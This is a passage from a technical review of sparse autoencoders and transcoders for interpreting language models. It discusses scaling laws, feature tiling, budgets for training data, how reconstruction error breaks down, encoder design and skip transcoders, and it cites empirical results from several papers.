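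p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents devoted to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when it occurs. The best dictionary of N latents divides them among the features so that this sum is as small as possible.

If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, one latent is enough for each. The best dictionary with N latents then covers the N most common features, and the avoidable loss comes from the rest. When the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the total frequency of the missing features is proportional to N^(−α). (This α is different from the α(k) above.) A long tail of rare features can therefore produce a power law in width without any curved features.

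Now suppose that every feature is curved and that n latents reduce its loss to n^(−β). At the optimum, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the total, so pᵢ nᵢ^(−β−1) must be the same for every feature. It follows that

nᵢ is proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)).

If β is larger than α, each common feature's share of the dictionary shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the number of features represented grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the most common features keep fixed shares of the dictionary as N grows. The number of features represented then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the loss falls as N^(−β).

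With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for instance, the most common feature takes about a third of the latents, and a dictionary ten times wider represents only five times as many features. With α = 0.2 and the same β, a tenfold increase in width gives 7.5 times as many features, so the problem would be much milder.

### Whether real SAEs tile common features

To estimate α for a real language model, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often they were active. On a log-log plot, frequency fell with rank at a slope of −0.74 in an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with 32,000. They inferred that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But under their own formula the slope should be −(1+α), which would make α negative, and their model doesn't allow that.

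*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) found steeper slopes of −1.00 to −1.20 in three TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which would put α between 0 and 0.2. The frequencies dropped more sharply among the rarest latents, although the sample of 100,000 tokens was too small to measure those well. Both estimates also assume that latents correspond to features. If 1,000 latents each cover part of one common feature, they will look like 1,000 rare features.

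The value of β depends on the shape of the features. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the distance from the centre also varied, the loss levelled off early, at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider a varying distance more realistic, and this result probably the best argument that tiling does not cause serious problems in practice.

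They also looked for tiling in real SAEs. If many latents tile a feature that has few degrees of freedom, each of them should have a neighbour that points in almost the same direction. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had such a neighbour. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. But in the one the researchers examined closely, none of those neighbours activated on any of the more than 250 million tokens tested.

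This test could easily miss the tiling of features with many degrees of freedom, which are the features likely to have a small β. If 10,000 latents tiled a sphere in eight dimensions, the cosine similarity between nearest neighbours would be only about 0.8 for evenly spread latents, or about 0.95 for randomly scattered ones.

Bhalla and colleagues find a messier pattern they call dilution, in which many redundant latents respond to the same curved feature, some to narrow parts of it and others to broad ones. In their synthetic tests with 512 latents, a small group of latents captured each feature best when k was about 4. At lower k, unrelated features shared latents, and at higher k, redundant latents became active. Extra latents may therefore overlap on old features instead of representing new ones or neatly tiling the old ones. But these tests don't measure how much of a large dictionary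 is lost to dilution.

The scaling laws provide weak evidence about whether tiling is a problem. If it is not, the loss should fall with exponent α. Peter and Søgaard's slopes imply an α of 0 to 0.2, which includes the width exponent of 0.16 for GPT-4, so rare features alone could explain GPT-4's scaling law. However, other language models have given width exponents more than twice as large.

### Differences between layers

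The GPT-4 law describes only one layer. *The Geometric Wall* extends the analysis to 844 JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, which cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. It compares the width exponent at each layer with measures of the activations' shape there, including curvature and intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which activations vary locally. It estimates curvature from how much worse a flat approximation becomes when a neighbourhood grows from 30 points to 200.

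Most layers have SAEs of only two widths. That is enough to calculate a slope but not to separate it from a floor, so the main analysis leaves out the floor. At k = 50, the error fell more slowly with width at layers where the activations had higher curvature and intrinsic dimension.

Curvature and intrinsic dimension both change gradually through the network, so depth alone might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers repeatedly held out a block of neighbouring layers and predicted its exponents from the other layers. The two properties together explained 83 per cent of the variation in the smaller model and 96 per cent in the larger one. The best prediction from depth alone explained 18 per cent in the larger model and did worse than guessing the average in the smaller one.

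Fitting a floor required SAEs of at least three widths, which were available at only six layers, three in each model. In both models, layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. This evidence is only suggestive, because three layers can be ranked in six ways, so random rankings would match in both models one time in 36.

Including the floor raised the exponents at the three layers of the smaller model from between 0.12 and 0.23 to between 0.38 and 0.40. To see why, suppose that the true exponent is 0.4 and that the floor and the shrinking part of the error are both 0.1. Quadrupling the width reduces the shrinking part to 0.057 and the total from 0.2 to 0.157. A fit without a floor would give an exponent of 0.17.

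This also weakens the paper's comparison with GPT-4. At the same relative depth, the Gemma exponents are within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.181, but they were fitted without a floor, while GPT-4's was fitted with one. The closest comparable figures are the 0.38 to 0.40 above, about twice GPT-4's exponent, so there is little sign of a universal exponent.

The fitted floors may also be too high, because the widest SAEs had too little training. Those with a million latents trained on 16 billion tokens, compared with 4 billion for those with 16,000. By the n^0.65 rule, they would have needed about 60 billion to be as close to convergence as the smaller ones. Undertraining raises the error at large widths, which flattens the curve and looks like a floor. In a few cases, a wider SAE had a higher error than a narrower one at the same sparsity. Approximation error can't cause that, because the wider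 dictionary could include the narrower one. The researchers removed these cases before fitting the law.

### Curvature and dimension varied separately

Curvature and intrinsic dimension tend to rise and fall together in the Gemma models, so *The Geometric Wall* also reports an experiment on 150 synthetic manifolds. Each started as a flat region of 4 to 16 dimensions inside a 128-dimensional space. The researchers left 13 flat and bent the rest by chosen amounts. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 and between 256 and 4,096 latents, using new points at every step. With unlimited data and the same stopping rule at every width, estimation error should have been small.

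The rate at which the error fell with width depended mainly on intrinsic dimension, which by itself explained 82 per cent of the variation, compared with 9 per cent for curvature. Curvature explained more of the variation in the error that remained at 4,096 latents, 51 per cent compared with 23 per cent for intrinsic dimension. The SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly, as expected, since these had at most 16 dimensions and the SAEs had 32 active latents.

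These percentages leave out manifolds with six or fewer dimensions. To a first approximation, a manifold with d dimensions can bend into at most d(d+1)/2 additional dimensions, so it occupies at most 27 in total when d = 6 and 35 when d = 7. The 32 active latents can cover 27 dimensions but not 35.

The results fit the n^(−4/q) rate given earlier for approximating a curved surface with flat pieces, where q is the number of degrees of freedom. Curvature affects only the constant factor, so it raises the error at every width but doesn't stop it from falling as width grows. The researchers treat the error at 4,096 latents as a stand-in for a floor, not as the limit at infinite width. At the six Gemma layers with fitted floors, the intrinsic dimension was about 15 to 26. If the same formula applied there, halving the error would take between 13 and 90 times as many latents. Over the widths available,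 such a slow decline could easily be mistaken for a floor.

### Fresh activations and repeated ones

Storing the activations for a large training run takes a lot of space. One activation from the middle of Meta's language model Llama-3.1 8B takes up 8 KiB, so 1.28 billion take up 9.54 TiB. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) investigates to what extent training an SAE repeatedly on a smaller set of stored activations can replace training on a larger set.

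They trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs on layer 15 of this model, with an average of 32 active latents. The SAEs had four widths, from 16,000 to 128,000 latents, and three training lengths: 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats. For each combination, the number of unique activations ranged from the full training length down to 1/128 of it.

More unique activations reduce estimation error in the strict sense, while longer training reduces optimisation error. These errors usually change together, but comparing runs of the same length separates them.

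Repetition has an obvious limit. If activations were independent, the chance that a feature of frequency p never appears among U of them would be

(1 − p)^U.

A feature that occurs once in 10 million activations has a 14 per cent chance of being absent from a store of 20 million activations, and a 2 per cent chance with 40 million. For a feature that occurs once in 100 million, the chance is 82 per cent with 20 million and 20 per cent with 160 million. Replaying stored activations cannot teach the SAE a feature that the store lacks. Real activations from the same passage are correlated, which makes gaps more likely, and an SAE probably needs far more than one example to learn a feature. Koriagin and colleagues therefore present the formula as a reason to run the experiment, not as a guarantee.

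In the experiment, explained variance rose quickly with the number of unique activations and then levelled off. The table gives results for the longest training runs. A store of activations counts as sufficient if the explained variance is within 0.005 of the best at that width. The true minimum sufficient size should be at or below the size shown.

| Latents | Best explained variance, 640M activations in training | Best explained variance, 1.28B activations in training | Smallest sufficient store tested, 1.28B | Reduction in storage |
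|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.652 | 0.653 | 20M | 64 times |
| 32,000 | 0.680 | 0.681 | 40M | 32 times |
| 64,000 | 0.700 | 0.703 | 80M | 16 times |
| 128,000 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 160M | 8 times |

Koriagin and colleagues report each saturation point as an interval from the smallest sufficient store to the next size tested. At this training length, the intervals run from 20–40 million activations for the narrowest SAE to 160–320 million for the widest. Across all three training lengths, using the smallest sufficient store reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64.

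The store size that sufficed grew in proportion to the dictionary width, at about 1,200 unique activations per latent. Since 32 latents are active on each activation, the average latent was active about 39,000 times in the store. Most latents therefore had plenty of examples, and the need for a larger store probably came from latents that were rarely active.

Training on too small a store of activations reduced the variance that SAEs explained. An SAE with 32,000 latents, trained on 128 million activations, explained 0.587 of the variance when only 1 million of them were unique and 0.661 when all were, a difference of 0.074. SAEs still needed much less data than worst-case theory suggests. For a dictionary of about 64,000 latents in 4,096 dimensions, the general bound on reconstruction error was uninformative even with a billion samples, but 80 million were enough in these experiments.

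The same levelling-off appeared at two other layers, in three sizes of the Qwen3 language model, and with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. For SAEs with 32,000 latents and a training length of 640 million, the sufficient store was 40 million for web text and Python code and 80 million for mathematical text. Halving the tolerance to 0.0025 doubled the sufficient store for web text and code. Each setting had only one training run, so random variation between runs could also change the sufficient store.

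Explained variance is a poor measure of how well a dictionary captures rare features. Suppose a feature occurs once in 10 million activations and accounts for a tenth of the variance when it does. Missing it would lower the explained variance by about one part in 100 million, and missing 1,000 such features would lower it by about one part in 100,000, which is still too little to notice. A dictionary that is large enough for good reconstruction may therefore be too small for a researcher looking for rare features.

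Koriagin and colleagues did check some measures of interpretability at the 640 million training length. Automated interpretability scores stayed high, and the accuracy of probes on a few latents hardly changed with the size of the store. In the SAEs with 32,000 and 64,000 latents, feature absorption got worse as the number of unique activations grew. This fits the earlier border collie example, where absorption lowered the training loss.

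### An error budget for one SAE

Koriagin and colleagues summarise their 96 runs with a formula for explained variance,

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 D^(−0.486) − 0.440 N^(−0.477),

where D is the width and N is the effective number of activations. The units are an inference: the formula reproduces the paper's results if D is in thousands of latents and N is in millions of activations. For 32,000 latents and 1.28 billion fresh activations, it gives 0.685, and the best SAE of that width and training length reached 0.681.

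When every activation is fresh, N is simply their number. With replay, each pass counts for less than the one before:

N = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))],  R* = 103.3 D^(−0.526).

U is the number of unique activations, and R is the number of passes after the first. R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and is about 17 for 32,000 latents. At that width, 40 million activations repeated for 32 passes are equivalent to about 600 million fresh ones. No number of passes can make a set of stored activations equivalent to more than about 18 times as many fresh ones. For 128,000 latents, the limit is about nine times.

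The formula also divides the unexplained variance into three parts. The figures below, for an SAE with 32,000 latents and 1.28 billion fresh activations, were calculated from the fitted formula and do not appear in the paper.

| Part of the error | Unexplained variance | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.240 | none |
| Limited width | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| Limited data and training | 0.015 | 0.004 |

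The floor makes up about three quarters of the total, and limited data and training account for only a twentieth. Doubling the width helps about four times as much as doubling the data, for a similar increase in training compute. According to the formula, the two gains would be equal at about 640,000 latents, but that is five times the width of the widest SAE in the study.

The measured advantage of width is even larger at this size. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 latents raised the explained variance by 0.022, while doubling the training length from 640 million to 1.28 billion raised it by less than 0.001, compared with the 0.006 predicted by the formula. At 128,000 latents, the same doubling raised it by 0.009, more than predicted. The formula doesn't capture this difference between widths because its data term is the same at every width when all activations are fresh. In practice, a wider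 dictionary needs more data to make use of its extra latents.

The floor is the largest part of the budget and the least certain, because four widths are too few to show how quickly the gains from widening shrink. At the longest training length, three successive doublings of the width raised the fraction of variance explained by 0.028, 0.022 and 0.017, each gain about 23 per cent smaller than the one before. If this pattern continued, unlimited width would leave 0.22 of the variance unexplained. If the gains shrank by only 11 per cent per doubling from then on, as the GPT-4 exponent for k = 32 implies, unlimited width would leave 0.14 unexplained.

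The floor also applies only to a sparsity budget of k = 32. At the same layer, a JumpReLU SAE with 32,000 latents, half the training length and about 100 active latents explained 0.763 of the variance, which is above the formula's limit of 0.760 for k = 32 with unlimited width and data.

Even at a fixed k, the floor includes inference error as well as approximation error. All 96 SAEs used a one-pass encoder, so any inference error that stays the same as width and data increase becomes part of the floor. Fitting the scaling law can't separate the two errors, but changing the encoder while keeping the dictionary fixed can.

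## Leftover error of dictionaries in real language models

An SAE's error on a real activation is the vector x − x̂, which researchers can compute without knowing any true features. Any structure in this vector may reveal flaws in the dictionary or the encoder. Researchers also change the encoder, measure how much the error disturbs the language model, and compare SAEs with dictionaries built from labels.

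### Splitting the error with a regression

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. It uses about 247,000 activations from 300 passages, skipping the first 200 tokens of each because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. The analysis has four steps for each SAE.

1. Compute the error e = x − x̂ for every activation.
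2. On 150,000 of the activations, use least squares to find the matrix B, plus an offset, that best predicts e from x.
3. On the other 97,000, measure how much of the variance of e this prediction captures.
4. Treat the prediction Bx as the linear part of the error and the remainder, e − Bx, as the nonlinear part.

Activations in this model have 3,584 dimensions, few enough that the regression has plenty of data. The regression's estimation error should add only about 2 per cent to the nonlinear part, by the formula given earlier for linear probes.

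The linear part made up 15 to 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. Another version of the paper gives the lower end as 30 per cent. The share was smaller for wider SAEs and for SAEs with more active latents. The squared length of the error was even easier to predict, with a linear probe on x capturing 86 to 95 per cent of its variance.

Some of this predictability is inevitable. If an SAE misses a fifth of the variance in every direction, and what it misses is uncorrelated with what it reconstructs, the best linear prediction of the error from the activation x is 0.2x, which explains 20 per cent of the error's variance. A much higher share means the SAE misses most of the variance in some directions and little in others. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs largely fail to learn some large subspaces of the activations.

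Shrinkage alone does not explain why a linear map can predict the error. The Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 per cent shorter than the activations, and a linear map can easily predict an error that is just a fraction of x. But if shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the measured similarity was about 0.5.

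### The two parts as width grows

At an L0 of about 60, the total fraction of variance unexplained at layer 20 follows the fitted curve

0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317),

where W is the number of latents. The nonlinear part stays at about 0.122 of the activation variance at every width. With 16,000 latents, these fits give a total of 0.31, of which 0.19 is linear. With a million latents, the total is 0.22 and the linear part is 0.10. Widening the dictionary therefore reduces only the linear part, and even that has a fitted floor, of 0.064. Engels and colleagues saw the same pattern on individual tokens. Allowing more active latents, on the other hand, did reduce the nonlinear part.

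The nonlinear part of the error may stay constant across SAE widths only in the middle of the network. At layers 9 and 31 of the same model, and at layers 5 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B, it fell somewhat as SAEs got wider. Gemma Scope has few SAEs to compare at those layers, so the decline and its size are both uncertain.

### What the parts contain

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues model the error as a sum of three things:

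e = absent features + dense component + introduced error.

Absent features are features that have no latent in the dictionary. The dense component is whatever a sparse sum cannot capture, such as noise. Introduced error comes from slight errors in the directions or weights of the features that the SAE has learned. Engels and colleagues hypothesise that the linear part consists mostly of absent features and the dense component, and the nonlinear part mostly of introduced error.

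They tested this on artificial activations made from an SAE's own reconstructions, so that the features were known. They deleted latents to create absent features, added noise to the activations to imitate the dense component, and added noise to the SAE's output to imitate introduced error. The regression's estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and its estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the output.

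They also trained new SAEs on each part of a real SAE's error. The SAE for the linear part left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small, and I doubt that they show two fundamentally different kinds of error.

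There is also an algebraic reason to interpret the "nonlinear error" cautiously. Since x is a linear function of itself, subtracting the best linear prediction from x − x̂ removes x entirely and leaves only the part of x̂ that no linear map can predict from x, with its sign reversed. The nonlinear error therefore measures how nonlinear the reconstruction is. It is zero for a perfect SAE and also for a useless one whose output is constant.

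Absent features alone can produce nonlinear error between these extremes. In the example of an SAE that misses a fifth of the variance in every direction, the total error is 0.2, of which 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 is linear and 0.16 is nonlinear, even though nothing is wrong with its learned features. In general, if the missing share is a, the nonlinear part is a(1 − a), which is largest when half the variance is missing.

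Engels and colleagues found a curve of this shape when they built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and removed some of the features. The unexplained variance rose and then fell as they removed more, although they had added no noise. They consider random directions a poor imitation of real activations, which is reasonable because the test worked with directions from a trained SAE. But those directions come from features the SAE has learned, and the features it misses may overlap more.

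Neither part of the error therefore matches a single term of the three-part split:

| Cause of the error | Part of the regression | Term of the three-part split |
|---|---|---|
| Features left out because the dictionary is too narrow | Linear if their directions are separate, otherwise both | Approximation |
| Features that would fit in the best dictionary but that training missed | Linear if their directions are separate, otherwise both | Estimation |
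| Dense component | Mostly linear in the artificial tests | Approximation |
| Slightly wrong directions | Probably nonlinear | Estimation |
| Weights that are all too small by the same factor | Partly linear | Inference |
| Wrong choice of latents | Probably nonlinear | Inference |

The regression can't separate estimation error from the other two terms because it uses SAEs that have finished training. Isolating estimation error would require SAEs trained on different amounts of data, whereas inference error is easier to isolate.

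### Better inference on the same dictionary

Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries of the layer 20 SAEs and replaced their encoders with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that codes each input by adding latents one at a time and readjusting the weights as it goes. It used as many latents on each input as the original encoder had. The total fraction of variance unexplained fell by "3 to 5%", and the nonlinear part barely changed.

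The paper does not specify whether this drop is absolute or relative. Elsewhere it uses "absolute" for differences in percentage points, which suggests that this drop is relative. With 16,000 latents, the total unexplained variance is 0.31. A relative drop would reduce it by only 0.01 to 0.016, and an absolute drop by 0.03 to 0.05, or 10 to 16 per cent of the error. With a million latents, an absolute drop would be 14 to 23 per cent of the error. Either way, more than three quarters of the error remains.

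The improvement also came almost entirely from the linear part of the error. Engels and colleagues suggest that gradient pursuit corrects easy errors such as shrinkage. If so, the linear part contains some inference error as well as features missing from the dictionary.

These figures are a lower bound on inference error because gradient pursuit is a greedy algorithm and can miss the best code. It also used the same number of latents as the encoder on each input, so the experiment could not detect whether the encoder allocated latents poorly across inputs.

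A small gain also does not rule out the problem suspected in the synthetic experiments, that training with a one-pass encoder leads to a poor dictionary.

### Training with a richer encoder

O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries with three kinds of encoder on layer 9 activations of GPT-2 Small, collected over 406 million tokens of web text. Each dictionary had 16,896 latents for 768-dimensional activations. The first encoder was the standard single layer with a ReLU, and the second was an MLP with a hidden layer of 8,448 units. The third was the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), a form of sparse coding that took 100 steps to infer each batch of codes.

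| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Average active latents | Latents that never activate | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP reduced the error by about 10 per cent while using fewer active latents. Because the dictionary changed along with the encoder, the reduction may come from both lower inference error and lower estimation error. The LCA result is harder to compare. Its codes were never exactly zero, so its count of active latents depends on ignoring weights below 0.00001. O'Neill and colleagues also say they had not optimised LCA for an experiment of this size.

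The interpretability scores are based on 500 latents sampled from each method. GPT-4o described each latent using the ten tokens that activated it most strongly and the tokens whose probability it raised or lowered most. A second copy of GPT-4o used the description to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The score is the F1 of these predictions.

O'Neill and colleagues can't yet explain why the MLP scored so much higher. Better inference alone probably doesn't explain it, because LCA also infers each code by optimisation and did no better than the standard SAE. The descriptions relied on each latent's strongest activations, and a latent may respond to something different when it is weakly active.

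The usual objection to a powerful encoder is that it may find features that the language model does not use. An activation contains a lot of information, and an MLP could combine it into a property that the model never computes. O'Neill and colleagues reply that many layers of non-linear computation produce the activations, so limiting the encoder to one layer is too strict. This is a fair point about how much computation an encoder needs, but it doesn't answer the objection. A latent can be easy to describe and still play no part in the model's computation. Showing that the model uses it would require intervening on the model, such as by removing the latent's contribution and measuring the effect.

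Better reconstruction can also make a dictionary less useful, as it did on synthetic data. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* reports that SAEs with a matching pursuit encoder do worse at sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to classify a labelled concept. The paper also warns that gradient descent can improve reconstruction in degenerate ways that make the latents worse.

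### The costs of sharing one encoder

In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) attribute several familiar faults to the shared encoder: absorption, splitting, latents that never activate, and latents that activate on far too many inputs. Training adjusts the single encoder to do well on average across all inputs, while an interpretability researcher wants the right code for each input. They tracked these faults during training and found that greater sparsity usually made several of them worse.

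To test the explanation, they reduced the encoder's role. In the semi-amortised version, the encoder provides a first guess and a few optimisation steps improve the code for each input. The non-amortised version omits this guess. Both versions significantly reduced various measures of the faults.

Solving for every code takes a lot of computation, so Sun and colleagues propose a partly local alternative, LocA-SAE. It groups latents by angular variance, which measures how widely the inputs that activate a latent differ in direction. A latent that responds to very different inputs is more likely to mix several concepts. Each group can then have its own encoder, which reduces the trade-offs involved in fitting many latents with one mapping, without requiring a separate optimisation for each input.

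But the encoder can't be the only cause of absorption. In the earlier border collie example, the code that leaves the "dog" latent inactive also has the smallest L1 penalty, so per-sample inference with that penalty would produce it too. When better inference reduces absorption on an unchanged dictionary, the dictionary must have allowed a better code that the encoder didn't produce.

### Whether SAE errors do unusual harm

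Errors of the same size can change a language model's predictions by different amounts. To measure an error's effect, researchers replace x with x̂ partway through the model's computation and see how much the next-token predictions change. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) re-examined Wes Gurnee's puzzling finding that SAE reconstructions changed GPT-2's predictions much more than random vectors at the same distance from x. If SAE errors were especially harmful, reducing their size might not make the reconstructions faithful to the model.

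Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the result but argued the comparison was unfair. Gurnee's random vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the later layers respond to only 100 of the 768 dimensions. A random error would then have, on average, only 13 per cent of its squared length in those 100 dimensions. An SAE's error could have nearly all of its length there, because the SAE learned from real activations.

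An earlier baseline, meant to be fairer, moved x towards another real activation, y. But the direction y − x contains −x, so this partly erases the original activation as well as adding something new. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations, y₁ − y₂, as the direction. Under the linear representation hypothesis, this difference is a weighted sum of feature directions, because any constant offset cancels. They also tried this with artificial activations that had the same mean and covariance as real ones.

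With either version, the average KL divergence was generally close to that of the SAE reconstructions. At layer 6, nearly all the SAEs with different L0 values matched the baseline, but the results varied considerably between layers. These results are averages over about 2 million tokens, and the pattern was less clear in the individual cases that Lee and Heimersheim checked.

The new baseline removes most of the puzzle, but SAE errors are still not harmless. They disturb the model about as much as an equally large random mixture of real features, as one would expect if the errors consist largely of missing or wrongly weighted features. Engels and colleagues also found that adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction restored the model's performance roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so the nonlinear part is not just noise that the model ignores.

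End-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's predictions rather than its activations, have large reconstruction errors, but mostly in directions to which the model is insensitive. Lee and Heimersheim scaled the error vectors of these SAEs to various lengths. The KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. A three-part split based on squared error would therefore make these SAEs look worse at explaining predictions than they are.

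Squared error can also miss structure that matters. Real GPT-2 activations sit on plateaus, where small changes hardly affect the model's output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tried to imitate real activations by adding up SAE latents. Matching the statistics and geometry of real combinations of latents made the imitations more realistic, but they still lacked these plateaus.

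### Dictionaries built from labels

For a narrow task, researchers can build a good dictionary by hand and use it as a standard. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) does this for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the parts of the model that solve this task and what they track: the name that occurs once, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

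Their dictionary has one vector for each possible value of these three attributes. The vector for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. To reconstruct an activation, they add the overall average to the three vectors that apply to the sentence. Each reconstruction therefore uses exactly three entries, all with a weight of 1.

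They tested the dictionary in several ways:

- **Sufficiency.** They replaced the activations with their reconstructions and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right name.
- **Necessity.** They removed the reconstruction, leaving only the overall average and the error, and checked whether the preference disappeared.
- **Control.** They subtracted the vector for one name and added the vector for another. The edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same token as it did with the activation from a sentence that really contained the new name.

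The labelled dictionary did well enough on these tests to serve as what Makelov and colleagues call a "skyline" for SAEs. It gives an upper limit on approximation error, because the best possible dictionary for an SAE must be at least as good as any known dictionary that is no wider and uses no more latents. If the SAE does worse than the labelled dictionary, the difference must come from training or from the encoder. The labelled dictionary needs no encoder, because the labels determine which vectors to use.

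SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, trained on activations from the task itself, passed the first two tests but were much worse than the labelled dictionary at control. TopK SAEs with three active latents came close to the labelled dictionary, even though each edit could remove only one latent and add one. Gated SAEs, which separate the decision to activate a latent from the choice of its weight, were also competitive. A dictionary with good control was available to all these SAEs, so the poor control of the ReLU and L1 design, the oldest of the three, was not due to approximation error.

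The control test also measures how much of the original activation an edit removes. Without this check, an SAE could score well with one latent for every combination of names and word order, about 100,000 in total. It would reconstruct each activation almost perfectly from a single latent. But changing one name would mean replacing the whole code, so the SAE would not have separated the attributes.

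SAEs trained on general web text did worse on all three tests. It is harder to tell which kind of error explains this gap, because these SAEs have to divide their latents among everything that occurs in web text. Even the best dictionary for web text might do badly on these sentences, in which case the gap would be approximation error.

The standard also depends on the quality of its labels. Makelov and colleagues chose attributes that earlier research had already linked to the model's computation, and the other sets they tried worked no better. Finding suitable attributes takes considerable work for each new task, and the method has so far been used on sentences that follow simple templates.

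## Error of transcoders in real language models

A transcoder has to predict the output of a component, usually an MLP layer, from the input alone, so its inference error includes any failure to imitate the component's computation.

Suppose a component computes the absolute value of a single number x. A dictionary with one direction can express every output, because the best weight is simply |x|, so approximation and estimation error are zero. But a single ReLU latent can't compute this weight. ReLU(x) is correct for positive inputs and returns zero for negative ones, and all of this error is inference error. A second latent with the same output direction removes it:

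|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A wider transcoder can have less inference error even if its extra latents only duplicate directions already in its dictionary. An SAE trained on the outputs would gain nothing from these duplicates.

Solving for the best code from the MLP's true output would measure this error, but it couldn't replace the encoder, because such a code leaves out how the input led to the output.

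### What a skip connection adds

Sparsity also limits how well a transcoder can follow an MLP. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) explains that a ReLU MLP is linear within each small region of its input space, and that its linear map there can have high rank. While the same k latents stay active, a transcoder's output can move in at most k dimensions, so with k = 32 it can copy the MLP's response along only 32 dimensions at a time. The resulting mismatch is approximation error if one treats the dictionary and encoder as a single unit.

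Their remedy, the skip transcoder, adds a full matrix S that acts directly on the input:

M(x) ≈ Dσ(Wx + b) + Sx + c.

The matrix computes the part that is linear everywhere, and it doesn't count towards the sparsity budget. In the absolute value example, |x| = x + 2ReLU(−x), so a skip transcoder needs one latent instead of two, and that latent is inactive for half of the inputs.

Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs on MLP outputs, and transcoders on the same MLPs, using 8 billion tokens for each. They replaced the real outputs with the reconstructions and measured how much the language model's prediction loss rose. They trained plain transcoders only on the smallest model in the table.

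| Language model | k | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

The plain transcoder did worse than the SAE, as expected, since it has to predict the output without access to it. Its loss also rose when k doubled. Approximation error can't explain that rise, because a larger budget should only help the best possible transcoder. The cause may be imperfect training, or that training minimised squared error rather than the language model's loss.

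The skip transcoder did better than the SAE on every model, but part of its advantage comes from the linear skip connection S, which computes some of the output that the latents would otherwise have to. If an MLP were almost linear, S alone could reproduce it with low error, without any interpretable features. Paulo and colleagues leave the analysis of S to future work.

Transcoders have a clearer advantage in interpretability. At the same reconstruction loss, transcoders and skip transcoders generally had higher automated interpretability scores than SAEs. In one test on Pythia-160M with k = 32, a language model was given a description of a latent and had to identify which texts activated it. It scored 70 per cent for the SAE, 79 for the transcoder and 81 for the skip transcoder. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had earlier found transcoders at least on par with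 SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Transcoders can also reconstruct better than SAEs when the true features are known. In the controlled setting of *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a transcoder's normalised squared error was 0.01, compared with 0.038 for an SAE. Its output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for the SAE's. The paper attributes this to the objective, since a transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour, and directions that are merely convenient for reconstruction are not enough for that. Another likely reason is that a transcoder has the same form as a simple MLP, so its encoder can in principle copy the computation exactly.

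### Replacing every MLP

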